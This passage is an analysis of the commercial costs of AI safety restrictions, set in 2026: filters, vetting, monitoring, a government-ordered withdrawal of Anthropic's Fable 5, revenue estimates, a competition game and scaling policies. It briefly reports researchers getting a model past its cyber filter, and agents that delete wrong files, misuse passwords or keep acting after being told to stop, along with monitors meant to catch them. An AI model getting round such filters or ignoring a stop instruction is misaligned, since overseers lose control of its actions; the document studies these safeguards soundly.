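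The conflict is harder to remove when honest and dangerous customers need the same answer. Vetting helps large organizations that can prove who they are, but a small security firm or an independent biologist still has to choose between a weaker model and an application that may not be worth the effort.

These tools are least effective against the risks from autonomy. A filter looks for restricted subjects, but an agent may delete the wrong files or use a password it shouldn't without involving any of those subjects. A fallback would give long jobs to a model that is worse at them, which removes the ability the customer is paying for. Vetting checks the customer's intentions, but the danger may come from the model. In the summer's security incidents, OpenAI and Anthropic were running the agents themselves, and both would have passed any vetting.

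A filter may take many steps to detect harmful work in a long task. In one of Anthropic's hacking tests, the filter flagged 407 of 410 runs, after an average of 27 turns (a turn is one step of the model's work). The delay did little harm in the test, since Anthropic says its filters kept Fable 5 from making any progress on hacking tasks. But an agent with access to a company's database could do a lot of damage in 27 turns.

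Monitoring a whole run is more promising, because it can catch an agent that drifts from its instructions one step at a time. OpenAI gives the example of a system that keeps acting after someone has told it to stop. But Anthropic rates monitoring as only weak protection against misaligned behavior by models that other organizations run, because Anthropic can see much less there than inside its own company.

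OpenAI relies mainly on training its models to behave well, and adds monitoring. In a simulation of more than 54,000 coding-agent tasks from inside the company, its new model GPT-6 Astra received about half as many flags for serious misbehavior as the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol. That is a real improvement, but if customers gave Astra twice as many tasks as Sol, the total number of flags would be about the same.

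Monitoring is at least affordable. Suppose a customer makes 1,000 agent runs a day at $250 each, the system flags 1% of them, and each alert takes half an hour to investigate at $100 an hour. The reviews cost $500 a day, compared with $250,000 for the runs. But someone who reads an alert in the morning can only clean up what the agent did overnight. To prevent damage, the system would have to pause the agent until a person reviewed the alert, so a false alarm could stop an overnight run just as a required approval would.

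## What restrictions and withdrawals have cost

Anthropic earns most of its revenue from its newest models, so delaying or withdrawing one can cost it a lot of money within weeks. The clearest case came in June 2026, when a US government order took Fable 5 off sale three days after its launch. The company's published accounts allow a rough estimate of the revenue lost, but the cost of its other restrictions is much harder to estimate from them.

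### How quickly new models replace old ones

*Anthropic's S-1 in seven charts* (Azhar, 2026) reports that more than 80% of Anthropic's revenue comes from models no more than six months old. *Anthropic, Adding It Up* (Cape Fear Advisors, 2026) takes the same figure from the prospectus and specifies that it covers third-quarter revenue from models released between April and September. *Post-Noise Notes on the Anthropic S-1* (Kedrosky, 2026) interprets the figure the same way. Revenue for that quarter was $16,956 million, according to *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute* (Rijo, 2026), so the new models earned more than $13.5 billion in three months.

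Customers change models quickly, so Anthropic has only a few months to earn most of the revenue from each one. If it had released nothing, it would still have lost less than 80% of its revenue, because many customers would have kept paying for the older models, and some who switched to Fable 5 or Opus 5 probably spent no more than before.

Suppose a model would earn $10 billion in the six months before its successor replaces it, and the company delays the model's release by two months without delaying the successor. The model loses a third of its selling time, worth about $3.3 billion. If the previous model brings in 80% of that revenue in the meantime, the delay costs the company about $670 million. If a rival has just released something better and the previous model brings in only half, the delay costs about $1.7 billion.

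Anthropic arranges long-term computing capacity 12 to 18 months before it becomes available, and Rijo reports that the company's purchase commitments and leases total about $895 billion, nearly all for computing and infrastructure. If a model is late, Anthropic may have to pay for chips before it has the sales to cover them.

### The June 2026 order

Anthropic released Fable 5 to the public and Mythos 5 to vetted partners on June 9. Amazon researchers then got Fable 5 to identify software flaws despite its filter. Amazon is one of Anthropic's biggest investors, but it also sells competing models. *Anthropic's IPO pitch has a new problem* (Roytburg, 2026) cites media reports that Amazon took the finding to the White House. Some of those reports say Amazon told Anthropic first.

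The order reached Anthropic at 5:21 p.m. on Friday, June 12. It barred all foreign nationals from both models, including those living in the United States and Anthropic's foreign employees. The company could not tell which users were foreign nationals, so it shut off both models for everyone that day but kept selling its older models.

Anthropic complained in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) that the government's letter gave no specific details of the security concern. The company argued that a narrow way around a filter did not justify recalling a model, and that the same standard would stop nearly all new releases across the industry. Roytburg reports that dozens of security executives signed a letter that weekend calling the skill at issue a normal feature of any model that writes secure code.

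In one case, Fable 5 had also written code showing how to exploit a flaw. Anthropic later said that every model it tested could do the same, including Haiku 4.5, one of its smaller models. The company had an obvious interest in this conclusion, but the test is fairly simple for others to repeat.

Anthropic could have withdrawn Fable without an order. According to a Politico report cited by Bove (2026) in *Anthropic’s AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff*, the administration had asked the company to pull the model voluntarily, and Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, resisted.

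On June 26, the government let Anthropic restore Mythos 5 to more than 100 US companies and federal agencies. It lifted the controls on both models on June 30, and Fable 5 returned worldwide on July 1. Customers who bought it through Amazon, Google or Microsoft had to wait for those services to switch it back on.

### The terms of the return

Fable 5 came back with the stricter cyber filter, which blocked Amazon's technique and more harmless coding requests as well. Anthropic also made several commitments to the government:

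- Government testers get expanded early access to models that advance the frontier in areas relevant to national security, and to the safeguards on those models.
- Anthropic investigates significant bypasses quickly and notifies the government.
- It sets up teams for joint research and gives the government a substantial amount of computing power for testing.

The company presents these as extensions of nearly two years of work with government testers. They could still cost more than the outage. If a new model adds $20 billion a year in revenue, as in the earlier example, each week that extra testing delays its release costs about $385 million. But testing that runs alongside the company's own checks might not delay the release.

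### The limited preview of GPT-5.6

The government also asked OpenAI to restrict its newest model, GPT-5.6, to vetted partners, according to *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models* (Sobhan, 2026). OpenAI lost only the extra sales that a wider release would have brought, because it did not have to withdraw an existing product and its other customers could keep using GPT-5.5.

OpenAI's third-quarter revenue of roughly $10 billion is about $109 million a day. If a general release of GPT-5.6 would have raised revenue by 10%, which is a guess, each day of the limited preview cost OpenAI about $11 million in revenue.

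The request may also have reduced Anthropic's losses. Customers who lost Fable 5 would have had more reason to leave if they could have bought OpenAI's newest model. How much this helped depends on how long the two restrictions overlapped.

### An estimate of Anthropic's lost revenue

Anthropic's revenue in the second quarter was $11,555 million, or about $127 million a day. Suppose Fable 5 would have earned 20% of that, and customers moved half of that spending to an older Claude model. Anthropic would then have lost the other half, $12.7 million a day, or about $229 million over the 18 days.

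Only the quarterly revenue and the length of the outage are known. The 20% and the half are assumptions, and the calculation also assumes that people who switched paid as much as before. But a customer who switched from Fable 5 to Opus 4.8 would have paid half as much for the same work. The table shows how the result changes under different assumptions.

| Fable 5's share of revenue | Spending that moved to an older model | Price of the older model | Loss per day | Loss over 18 days |
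|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 50% | Same | $12.7 million | $229 million |
| 20% | 50% | Half | $19.0 million | $343 million |
| 20% | 90% | Half | $14.0 million | $251 million |
| 5% | 90% | Half | $3.5 million | $63 million |

Most of the spending probably moved to an older model. Fable 5 had been on sale for three days, so most of its business customers had been using something else the week before and could go back to it. For the same reason, 20% is probably too high for the first days of the outage, though customers would have kept switching to Fable 5 during the 18 days if it had stayed on sale.

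Two other adjustments roughly cancel out. About 80% of first-half revenue came from customers who pay by usage, according to Kedrosky. Subscribers pay the same fee whichever model they use, so Anthropic lost their money only if they cancelled. Accounting for this could reduce the estimate by up to a fifth. But revenue was rising fast, so the quarterly average understates June revenue. The research firm Sacra estimates that Anthropic's annualized revenue had reached $65 billion by July, or $178 million a day. Using that figure would raise the estimate by up to 40%.

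The range in the table is about 0.5% to 3% of second-quarter revenue. The lost profit was probably smaller, because Anthropic was short of capacity that summer and could use the freed computing power for other customers or for research. In the third quarter, it spent $5 billion on computing under short-term commitments, at much higher prices than under its long-term contracts.

### Forced and voluntary withdrawals

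The June case looks more expensive than a voluntary restriction would be, partly because customers had no warning and any software they had built on Fable 5 since the launch stopped working on a Friday evening. A company that plans a restriction can give notice and help customers move. It can also restrict a single subject, as Anthropic did with biology, instead of removing the whole model. If it holds a model back before launch, no customers depend on it yet.

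Other features of the June case probably kept its cost low. Anthropic told customers it was working to restore access as soon as possible, so many of them had a reason to wait. They might have moved to OpenAI if Anthropic had announced that Fable 5 was too dangerous to sell and would not return. Withdrawing a model after six months would also disrupt far more customers than withdrawing it after three days.

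The cause of a withdrawal affects customers too. Roytburg quotes David Linthicum, a cloud analyst, who expected the order to make other companies wary of releasing models and to push foreign customers toward suppliers in their own countries. A German bank, for example, might reasonably hesitate to rely on a product that the US government can switch off overnight, but it would have less reason to worry about a company that occasionally delays a model for safety testing.

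Investors don't seem to have expected the order to do lasting damage. Anthropic's funding round in May valued it at $965 billion. By mid-October, according to a Reuters report cited by Cape Fear Advisors, people at an investor meeting were discussing a valuation of about $1.5 trillion. But revenue had grown so much in between that a modest discount for political risk would be hard to detect.

Despite these differences, the estimate gives some idea of scale. Even if all $229 million of lost revenue were profit, an 18-day withdrawal would be worthwhile for a $1 trillion company if it avoided a 0.023% chance of a disaster that destroyed the company. A short pause is therefore worth the lost revenue if the company has any serious reason to think a model is dangerous. A permanent withdrawal would cost much more, because losing $12.7 million a day adds up to $4.6 billion a year.

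### The third-quarter slowdown

Anthropic's growth slowed sharply in the quarter after the withdrawal. The first two rows of the table come from subtracting Sacra's partial-year totals.

| Quarter | Revenue | Increase on the previous quarter | Growth |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fourth quarter of 2025 | $2.0 billion | $0.7 billion | 48% |
| First quarter of 2026 | $4.7 billion | $2.7 billion | 132% |
| Second quarter of 2026 | $11.6 billion | $6.8 billion | 144% |
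| Third quarter of 2026 | $17.0 billion | $5.4 billion | 47% |

Growth of 47% in three months is still extremely fast. It is almost exactly the rate of late 2025, before the unusually fast first half of 2026. Even so, the third quarter was the first on record in which Anthropic added less revenue than in the quarter before. It added $1.4 billion less, and some investors told Reuters they were disappointed.

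Price cuts account for part of the gap. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic’s growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter*, reports that lower prices on new models and contractual discounts reduced revenue by about $600 million between the two quarters. That is about 40% of the gap if there was no similar reduction in the spring. These price cuts have more to do with competition than with safety.

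**The withdrawal** is a poor direct explanation for the slowdown in revenue growth. The outage ran from June 12 to the end of June, so nearly all of it fell in the second quarter, when growth was fastest. If it cost $229 million, second-quarter revenue would have been about $11.8 billion without it, and third-quarter growth would have been 44% instead of 47%, making the slowdown slightly worse.

The order could still have reduced revenue later, if customers left for good or the stricter filter annoyed programmers. But to explain the whole $1.4 billion, it would have had to cut Anthropic's revenue for the quarter by about 8%, which seems like a lot for a model that customers had used for three days.

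**The 30-day data retention rule** probably did some harm. Anthropic admitted in its June statement that storing Fable customers' data "carries real costs for us with customers", and Mowshowitz lists the rule among the reasons for the slowdown. It applied to all Fable customers for the first 62 days of the quarter, until Anthropic relaxed it on September 1.

The rule would explain the whole gap only if it cost Anthropic $23 million a day in those two months. Firms that refused the rule could still buy Opus. If they did the same work on Opus at half the price, a loss that large means they would otherwise have spent $46 million a day on Fable, a quarter of Anthropic's revenue. Regulated firms are important customers, but they probably wouldn't have spent that much on one model. A smaller loss, perhaps a few hundred million dollars, is quite plausible.

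Mowshowitz also offers **weaker models** as an explanation, saying that people disliked Opus 4.7, 4.8 and 5. This overlaps with data retention, because a law firm that could not accept Fable's data retention rule had to use Opus. The rule would have cost Anthropic very little if Opus had been as good as Fable, so dissatisfaction with Opus made this safety restriction more expensive.

Competition from OpenAI alone could explain the whole gap. If OpenAI's sales to businesses doubled from the previous quarter, they grew by at least $2.5 billion. If a little over half of that would otherwise have gone to Claude, Anthropic's revenue would be $1.4 billion lower. Mowshowitz also says OpenAI's Astra model was impressive.

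**Summer vacations**, which some people claim reduce AI use, are the weakest explanation. In 2025, Anthropic's revenue was higher in the third quarter ($1.4 billion) than in the entire first half (about $1.2 billion), so any seasonal dip was too small to see. A dip could matter more now that more of the customers are large companies with regular working hours.

Monthly figures would help separate these causes. If data retention was the main problem, growth should have picked up soon after September 1. Sacra estimates annualized revenue of $65 billion in July and $80 billion at the end of October, but two estimates aren't enough to tell when growth changed. Fable 5.1 also came out in September, with fewer cyber interruptions, so even a clear recovery could have several causes.

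On this evidence, safety restrictions probably cost Anthropic some sales in the third quarter, mainly through data retention. Price cuts and OpenAI's growth better explain most of the slowdown.

### The dispute with the Pentagon

Anthropic lost the US military as a customer over limits on how it could use Claude. The company refused to allow its models to be used for every lawful purpose, and objected in particular to mass surveillance of Americans and fully autonomous weapons. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic’s S-1 risk factors include human extinction*, describes what followed:

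- **February:** President Trump said he had directed all federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's technology. The Department of War, as the administration calls the Defense Department, also designated the company a "supply-chain risk".
- **August:** a federal district court largely sided with Anthropic. It ruled that the government had retaliated against the company and violated its right to free speech.
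- **September:** a divided appeals court panel upheld the designation, and Anthropic asked the full court to rehear the case.

By mid-June, the department said it had moved at least two-thirds of its AI work off Anthropic's models, Roytburg reports. It also said it would no longer depend on a single AI provider. Even if Anthropic wins in court, it will probably have to share this business with competitors.

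These limits were terms Anthropic set for a customer, unlike the restrictions on hacking and biology, which remove a skill from the model or filter questions about it. The customer had many other uses for Claude, and Anthropic lost that business too. A company that counts only the sales it refuses will miss this kind of loss when it estimates what a restriction costs.

The government revenue Anthropic lost was probably small relative to its total revenue. If federal agencies would have spent $500 million a year, an invented figure, the loss would equal about 0.7% of the company's third-quarter revenue projected over a year. Bove writes that Anthropic still relies heavily on federal contracts, but its revenue more than doubled in the quarter when the dispute broke out and more than doubled again in the next.

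The effect on sales to other customers could be larger. Anthropic warns investors that the dispute could do it "significant reputational harm" however the case ends, and that customers might delay or cancel purchases or demand extra protection in their contracts. If private customers cut their spending by 1% because of the designation, Anthropic would lose nearly $680 million a year, more than the hypothetical $500 million from the government. Anthropic is growing so fast that a loss of that size wouldn't show in its spring results.

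### Customers who broke the rules

Anthropic also loses money when it enforces its existing rules. Customers it later identified as breaking its usage policies or commercial terms accounted for 5% to 7% of its revenue in the first nine months of 2026. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Says Customers It Flagged Accounted for 5% to 7% of Revenue* (2026) gives total revenue for the period as $33.2 billion, so these customers paid Anthropic between $1.7 billion and $2.3 billion, several times the highest estimate for the June outage.

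The company told investors that stricter enforcement may reduce revenue and growth, but that it does not know when or by how much. If enforcement had removed a quarter of this revenue, Anthropic would have lost roughly $400 million to $600 million over the nine months.

Much of this money may have nothing to do with catastrophic risk, since a customer can break commercial terms without doing anything dangerous. But the figure, published in a prospectus, shows that enforcement can be expensive and that the company has a financial reason not to look too hard for violations.

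### What restriction may have earned

Restriction can also bring in money. Anthropic briefly set a premium price for Mythos Preview. Claude Security earns revenue from a skill that Anthropic would otherwise have to block for most customers. Enterprise Frontier Safeguards should bring back some of the regulated firms that left because of the original retention rule, but that would only reverse a loss the rule caused, so it shouldn't count as a gain from safety.

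*Anthropic's Safety Superpower*, from the business newsletter Stratechery, argues more broadly that the policies Anthropic adopts for safety also tend to be good for business, though it accepts that the company's leaders sincerely believe in the danger. For example, a company that limits direct access to its models for safety reasons can steer customers toward its own applications, where it keeps more of the profit. Storing customers' data would also be commercially valuable if Anthropic ever decided to train on it.

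So far, the retention rule is evidence against part of this argument. Stratechery predicted in June that Anthropic would eventually use the data if the rule did not drive away many customers. But business customers objected, and Anthropic spent the summer designing a system that leaves the data with them. The company gave up most of the rule to win back sales.

Stratechery is more convincing about recruitment. It argues that Anthropic can offer researchers both the chance to build extremely powerful AI and the belief that they are the right people to do it safely, and that many have left OpenAI to join it. Anthropic's warning to investors, reported by Nolan, supports this. The company says many employees joined because of its safety mission, and that morale could fall and people could leave if they feel it isn't living up to its values.

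A small advantage in hiring could be worth more than Anthropic lost in the June outage. If better researchers let the company finish a model one week sooner, and the model adds $20 billion a year in revenue, the company gains about $385 million. Nobody has measured how many researchers choose Anthropic for its safety policies, or how much they speed up its work. Most of them were also joining one of the fastest-growing companies in the world, and its growth and the rising value of its shares may have attracted them too.

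## Release decisions and safety commitments under competition

A company with no competitors decides whether to restrict a dangerous capability by weighing the profit it would lose against the share of the expected harm that it would bear itself. Restriction is less attractive when a rival sells the same capability. The company that restricts it still loses sales, but the risk may barely fall because dangerous customers can also switch to the rival.

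### A game with two companies

Suppose companies A and B each earn $5 billion a year in profit from selling the same dangerous capability. If one stops selling, the other picks up 80% of that business and earns $9 billion. The yearly chance of a disaster is 0.6% when both sell and 0.55% when only one does, since an attacker needs only one seller. Each company is worth $1 trillion, and a disaster involving either company's model would destroy both companies. The table shows each company's profit minus its expected loss, in billions of dollars a year.

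| | B restricts | B sells |
|---|---|---|
| A restricts | A: 0, B: 0 | A: –5.5, B: +3.5 |
| A sells | A: +3.5, B: –5.5 | A: –1, B: –1 |

A does better by selling, whatever B does. If B restricts, A makes $3.5 billion by selling and nothing by restricting. If B sells, A loses $1 billion by selling and $5.5 billion by restricting. B is in the same position, so both sell, and each ends up $1 billion worse off than if both had restricted (a prisoner's dilemma).

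Society has much more at stake. If the disaster would do $10 trillion of harm, the expected harm is $60 billion a year when both companies sell and $55 billion when one does. By restricting alone, A would give up $5 billion in profit and prevent only a twelfth of the expected harm.

If the risk were higher, say a 1% chance of disaster with two sellers and 0.95% with one, a company that sold alone would make $9 billion in profit against an expected loss of $9.5 billion. A would then restrict if it trusted B to do the same, but would still sell if it expected B to sell. Reliable evidence about each other's behavior would therefore be enough to keep both companies from selling, unlike in the original game, where each would gain by breaking an agreement.

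### When a rival is a poor excuse

If B can't build the capability yet, A can prevent all $55 billion of expected harm by withholding it, so "someone else will sell it anyway" is a bad argument for a company with a real lead. Anthropic was close to this position in April 2026, when it withheld Mythos Preview. But a lead doesn't last, and by June Anthropic expected many others to catch up within 6 to 12 months.

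The argument also fails if B copies whatever A does, because A is then choosing between both companies restricting and both selling, and it does better when both restrict. Anthropic and OpenAI both vet customers for their strongest hacking models. But OpenAI started its vetting program two months before Anthropic announced Project Glasswing, so this isn't a clear case of one company following the other.

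Finally, a rival's model may be good enough for most customers but not for an attacker. Opus 5 was about as good as Mythos 5 at finding software flaws but much worse at exploiting them. If a rival's best model were similar to Opus 5, a company that restricted Mythos 5 could lose many honest customers to that rival and still make attacks harder.

### Anthropic's promise to pause

Anthropic's promises in its original safety framework did not depend on what rivals did. PC Gamer's *Anthropic ditches its defining safety promise to pause dangerous AI development* quotes the commitment to "temporarily pause training of more powerful models" if the company's safety measures fell behind. The October 2024 revision made the testing rules more flexible but kept the promise not to train or release models without adequate safeguards.

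Anthropic dropped the promise in its *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (2026), which took effect on February 24. The company told Business Insider that the decision reflected "heightened competition" and a lack of effective regulation, according to Firstpost's *Anthropic no longer bound by its own AI safety pauses*. Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* reports that an executive told TIME that making commitments alone made no sense if competitors were "blazing ahead".

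A later revision, Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), gives the reasoning in more detail, and its argument closely resembles the game above. It argues that if one developer pauses while others continue without strong safeguards, the least careful companies set the pace, and the developer that paused loses its ability to do safety research. Anthropic therefore separates what it plans to do itself from what it thinks the whole industry should do, and says it cannot commit to meeting the industry-wide standard on its own.

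In *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, Mowshowitz says many outsiders who follow Anthropic closely think it broke its word. *The Trillion-Dollar Pause* points out that Anthropic raised $30 billion at a $380 billion valuation in the same month. The timing doesn't show that Anthropic's reasoning is wrong, though it looks bad.

A better criticism is that Anthropic gave up the promise before it had to choose between pausing and keeping up with a rival. Anthropic admits that this situation "has not yet arisen". Changing the policy openly in advance was arguably more honest than breaking it in the middle of a race. But a promise to pause even if it means falling behind is worth little if the company can withdraw it when falling behind becomes likely.

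### The promises that remain

Under the July 2026 version of the policy, Anthropic promises to delay development and release in two situations:

- **It has a clear lead.** It has a "highly capable" model or will very soon, and clear evidence that no competitor is about to build one. It will then delay as needed until it can make a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained, or until it no longer thinks it has a significant lead.
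- **Its rivals are careful.** It has strong evidence that every competitor with such a model, or close to one, can make that argument. It will then delay until its own safeguards are at least as good as theirs.

Restraint works in these situations because either nobody else can sell the capability or everyone else is being careful too. The policy includes no commitment to delay in a close race with a careless rival, when the pressure to sell is greatest. Anthropic says it would "strongly consider" pausing in other cases, but it doesn't commit to it.

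A "highly capable" model is one that crosses the policy's threshold for automated AI research. Anthropic told investors in November that it had met that threshold, but it probably doesn't have to delay a model. Amodei says the leading US companies are rarely more than a few months apart, so clear evidence of a lead will be hard to find. Strong evidence that every competitor is careful would be at least as hard to get without access to their internal systems.

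### What companies must do at a threshold

Anthropic's duties depend on which capability threshold a model reaches. For a model that could help people with basic technical training make known chemical or biological weapons, the company must keep filters at least as robust as its first Constitutional Classifiers, along with access controls and security against theft. For a model that could help develop new weapons, it extends those protections to more uses and advises policymakers on detecting the threat.

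At the threshold for automated AI research, Anthropic plans to log all critical development work and have AI check the logs for security threats and misbehavior. It also plans ambitious security research, regular tests of whether its models behave as intended, and risk reports that outsiders review. It recommends a much stricter standard for the industry, under which a company should be able to argue strongly that its model won't make even users backed by leading states significantly more likely to cause a catastrophe, whether they buy access or steal the model.

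Under the April 2025 version of OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, a model with "high" capability needs safeguards that sufficiently reduce the risk of severe harm before release, and a model with "critical" capability needs them during development as well. If Astra is at the critical level in cybersecurity, which OpenAI couldn't rule out, the framework required safeguards before the model was finished.

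The same framework lets OpenAI lower its requirements if a rival releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. OpenAI must first confirm that this has happened and judge that lowering them won't meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm. It must also announce the change and remain more protective than the rival.

The February 2025 version of Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* said that some safeguards do much less good if only one company uses them, and that whether Google DeepMind adopted them might depend on what other companies did. This was closer to the position Anthropic adopted a year later.

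| Framework | When a model crosses a threshold | If a rival is less careful |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, July 2026 | Apply the planned safeguards for that threshold and report on the risk | May go ahead, but needs extra approval if this argument plays a major role |
| OpenAI, April 2025 | Have sufficient safeguards before release, and during development at the critical level | May lower its safeguards if it meets the conditions above |
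| Google DeepMind, February 2025 | A company governance body must approve the safety case before general release | May not adopt some of the recommended safeguards |

As written, OpenAI's promise is the firmest of the three, because the requirements stay in force until a rival has released something dangerous. But OpenAI judges whether the conditions hold. Staying "more protective" than a careless rival may also require very little protection. If the rival's filter catches 50% of harmful requests, a company that used to catch 95% could drop to 60% and still be more protective.

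Anthropic has made it harder to justify a release by pointing to competitors. Normally, its chief executive and the officer responsible for the policy decide whether to go ahead. If the decision relies heavily on the argument that other companies' models pose the risk anyway, the risk report must be approved by both the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a group of trustees with no financial stake in the company. The report must also compare Anthropic's safeguards with its competitors' and describe what the company has done to encourage regulation. These requirements don't force Anthropic to delay the release.

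### The case for selling at the frontier

Although a company worried about catastrophe could stay out of the AI race, Anthropic usually argues that it needs to compete to influence how others build AI. Revenue pays for computing and staff, and staff need access to the strongest models to study how those models fail.

Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, calls a company's influence on its competitors' safety practices a "Race to the Top". Competitors can copy published safety methods, and they compete for the same researchers. Amodei asks new employees who joined because of a safety practice to give that reason to the companies they turned down. After a few have done so, Amodei says, those companies become much more interested in the practice.

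This is one executive's account, but the mechanism is plausible because AI companies compete hard for a small number of researchers. But companies that copy Anthropic's good practices may also follow it in weakening commitments. According to Mowshowitz, critics of the February revision asked why anyone else should make a commitment that Anthropic won't.

Amodei admits that a leading company has more influence but also speeds up the whole field. He says in a footnote that the Race to the Top still works for a company that isn't in the lead, though less powerfully. So leading is justified only if the extra influence outweighs the effect of speeding up the field.

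According to Nolan, Amodei has put the chance that AI destroys humanity at between 10% and 25%. Suppose the chance would be 10% without Anthropic, and the company raises it to 11% by speeding up the race. Its safety work and its influence on others would then have to reduce the risk by one percentage point, or about 9%, to return it to 10%. Nobody has measured either effect, so both supporters and critics of the strategy rely heavily on judgment.

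### Does the need for revenue decide the policy?

In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Karpf (2026) agrees with Amodei that commercial incentives can cause a race to the bottom, but objects that Amodei's company is winning that race and was preparing to sell shares while it asked for a slowdown. Karpf argues that even if the concern is genuine, the industry should not be trusted to police itself.

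Anthropic needs a lot of money. *Anthropic’s S-1 embodies all the contradictions of the AI boom* (Garfinkle, 2026) reports that in the first half of 2026 the company spent about $9.7 billion on computing for model research and development alone, or about 60% of its revenue. It also spent more than $3 billion on marketing. Its long-term computing contracts make a long pause even harder to afford.

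Sharma (2026), in *Anthropic’s IPO filing raises a costly question*, recommends that before approving a launch, boards model a 90-day delay to see whether using a safeguard would cause a financial crisis. If such a delay cost Anthropic 20% of its third-quarter revenue, the company would lose about $3.4 billion. According to Mowshowitz, Anthropic had $131 billion on hand before it went public, so the loss would be less than 3% of its cash.

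Ordinary shareholders also have little power to prevent a delay. According to the cover of Anthropic's prospectus, the trust can elect and remove most of the board, and the founders' special share carries 50.1% of the votes on most other matters. This protects the directors from investors who want faster growth, but it makes safety depend on the founders, who, by Mowshowitz's reading, can overrule the trust if employees support them. According to Sharma, outside shareholders can enforce the trust's terms in court only if they have held at least 10% of a large class of voting shares for a year.

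Anthropic can miss a quarterly sales target without serious harm, and its shareholders can't easily punish it for doing so. The more important commercial pressure is the fear of falling behind. If Anthropic lost its lead, it would lose future sales and, by its own theory, influence over safety.

### Slowing down alone

In the October prospectus, Anthropic was unwilling to slow down alone. According to Mowshowitz's summary, the company would unilaterally accept outside evaluators inside the company, but insisted that any wider slowdown cover the whole industry. If AI that improves AI is as vital to Anthropic's plans as Mowshowitz believes, slowing that work alone would threaten its whole business.

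Five weeks later, Anthropic did slow down somewhat. Ortutay (2026) reports in *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* that the company postponed training by at least six weeks to improve security and alignment. Amodei said no specific incident had caused the delay. Lotz (2026) reports in *Anthropic CEO delays model training, urges AI guardrails* that pretraining would start in January at the earliest.

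Parekh (2026), in *AI*, lists several other steps that Anthropic announced the same day:

- For the first 14 days after training a model that advances the frontier, staff won't use it to make future models more capable. They can still use it for safety and security work.
- More than 100 additional technical staff are moving to alignment, security and safeguards, including some of the most senior people working on capabilities.
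- The company won't release new frontier models to the general public until its filters against misuse improve.

If the next model would add $20 billion a year in revenue, as in the earlier example, a six-week delay would cost about $2.3 billion. Giving up that much revenue counts against the claim that Anthropic will not act alone. But the company had released Fable 5.2 three weeks before the announcement, so it still had a new model to sell. Amodei also describes the steps as experiments, not permanent commitments.

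Investors didn't seem to mind the delay. Anthropic's shares rose about 8% in early trading, Parekh notes, though other news may have contributed. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model*, reports that the announcement came amid growing criticism from the AI safety community, which had once been the company's closest ally. A short delay can therefore help a company with its critics and on the stock market. A delay that let a competitor take its customers can't be expected to get the same reaction.

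### Proposals to bind every company

On July 28, 2026, more than 1,100 employees of AI companies published an open letter, *Pacing the Frontier*. They asked the US government to support an international effort to develop tools to "deliberately pace" automated AI development. Many of the signers probably own shares in their employers, so what they asked for could cost them money.

In September, Amodei (2026) proposed a three-step plan in *We Must Pace the Frontier*. Each company would give outside evaluators the kind of access its employees have. Companies in democratic countries would then agree on safety standards and limits on the rate of progress, and governments would seek a wider agreement that included authoritarian states. Anthropic immediately committed to the first step. Amodei said some forms of coordination between companies would be legally difficult without government support,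 presumably because competition law restricts agreements between rivals to hold back products.

The industry's warnings met "political intransigence" in Washington, according to PBS News' *Tech CEOs call for AI regulation* (2026). David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, said it was up to developers to make their technology safe and that fear of AI was "becoming a panic", according to CBS News' *It's up to AI developers to ensure their tech is safe*.

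In November, Amodei proposed a law for companies at or near the frontier. As Parekh summarizes it, the law would have five parts:

1. Companies assess the risks whenever they start training a frontier model or using it internally, and disclose serious incidents.
2. Government testers or licensed outside firms test the models, with the power to block training as well as release.
3. Outside evaluators work inside each company, much as supervisors do at banks.
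4. Companies wait before using a significantly more capable model to help build the next one.
5. Companies can't train or release models above certain capability thresholds unless safety and security have improved to match.

Amodei suggests a legally required wait of perhaps 60 to 90 days, compared with the 14 days Anthropic has adopted. Under the assumptions used earlier to compare rules for staff, researchers who use the older model for 60 to 90 days lose about 9 to 14 days of progress, which delays roughly $500 million to $740 million in revenue. A 14-day wait would delay about $115 million.

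A company gives up fairly little by waiting to use a new model to develop its successor, because researchers can keep working with the older model and the company can, in principle, sell the new one in the meantime. The wait gives the company time to find out whether the new model is trustworthy before it influences its successor. Waiting doesn't stop a customer from using the new model to build a weapon, which the tests and capability thresholds are meant to address.

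The evaluators may matter most for how competing companies respond to one another. They could tell each company whether its rivals were keeping their promises. Anthropic's promise to match careful rivals takes effect only once it has strong evidence about competitors, which the evaluators could also supply.

### The charge of regulatory capture

Sacks called the November plan "regulatory capture", a term for rules that are supposed to control an industry but end up serving the companies in it, according to Axios' *AI leaders beg* (December 2026). He had already argued in September that companies don't need the government's permission to slow down, according to Bolt's *David Sacks Just Called Big AI's Bluff* (2026) in the conservative outlet Townhall.

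Sacks is right that a company can slow down without a law, and Anthropic has now done so for at least six weeks. But a sincere company would still ask for a law because, in the payoff table, a company that restricts alone loses customers to its rival and still faces most of the risk. A company that cared only about hurting its rivals would ask for a law too, so a company's request is little evidence of its motive.

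Mandatory tests and resident evaluators are easier for a company with $131 billion in cash than for a startup. Amodei's plan covers only companies near the frontier, which spares most small firms, but a challenger would face the full cost of compliance just as it caught up. The wait would probably favor challengers, because it applies to whichever company has just built a significantly better model. A market leader that only wanted to protect its lead would be unlikely to propose that rule.

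The greater danger is that the leading companies will write the tests. They know the most about the technology, and they could set standards that their own models already meet. Some supporters of regulation share this concern. Noah (2026), in *There's a Right Way to Regulate AI*, thinks Trump is wrong to say that AI needs no regulation, but doesn't want to leave the solution to Anthropic and OpenAI. Independent testers and public standards would address much of this concern while keeping the common rule.

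### What a common rule would remove

A common rule would stop a company from losing customers to less careful rivals that the rule also covers. In the payoff table, A is $4.5 billion a year worse off if it restricts while B keeps selling. If a law makes both restrict, each is $1 billion better off than when both sell. A delay that applies to everyone also costs a company less than delaying alone, because customers have nowhere better to go and many will keep paying for older models.

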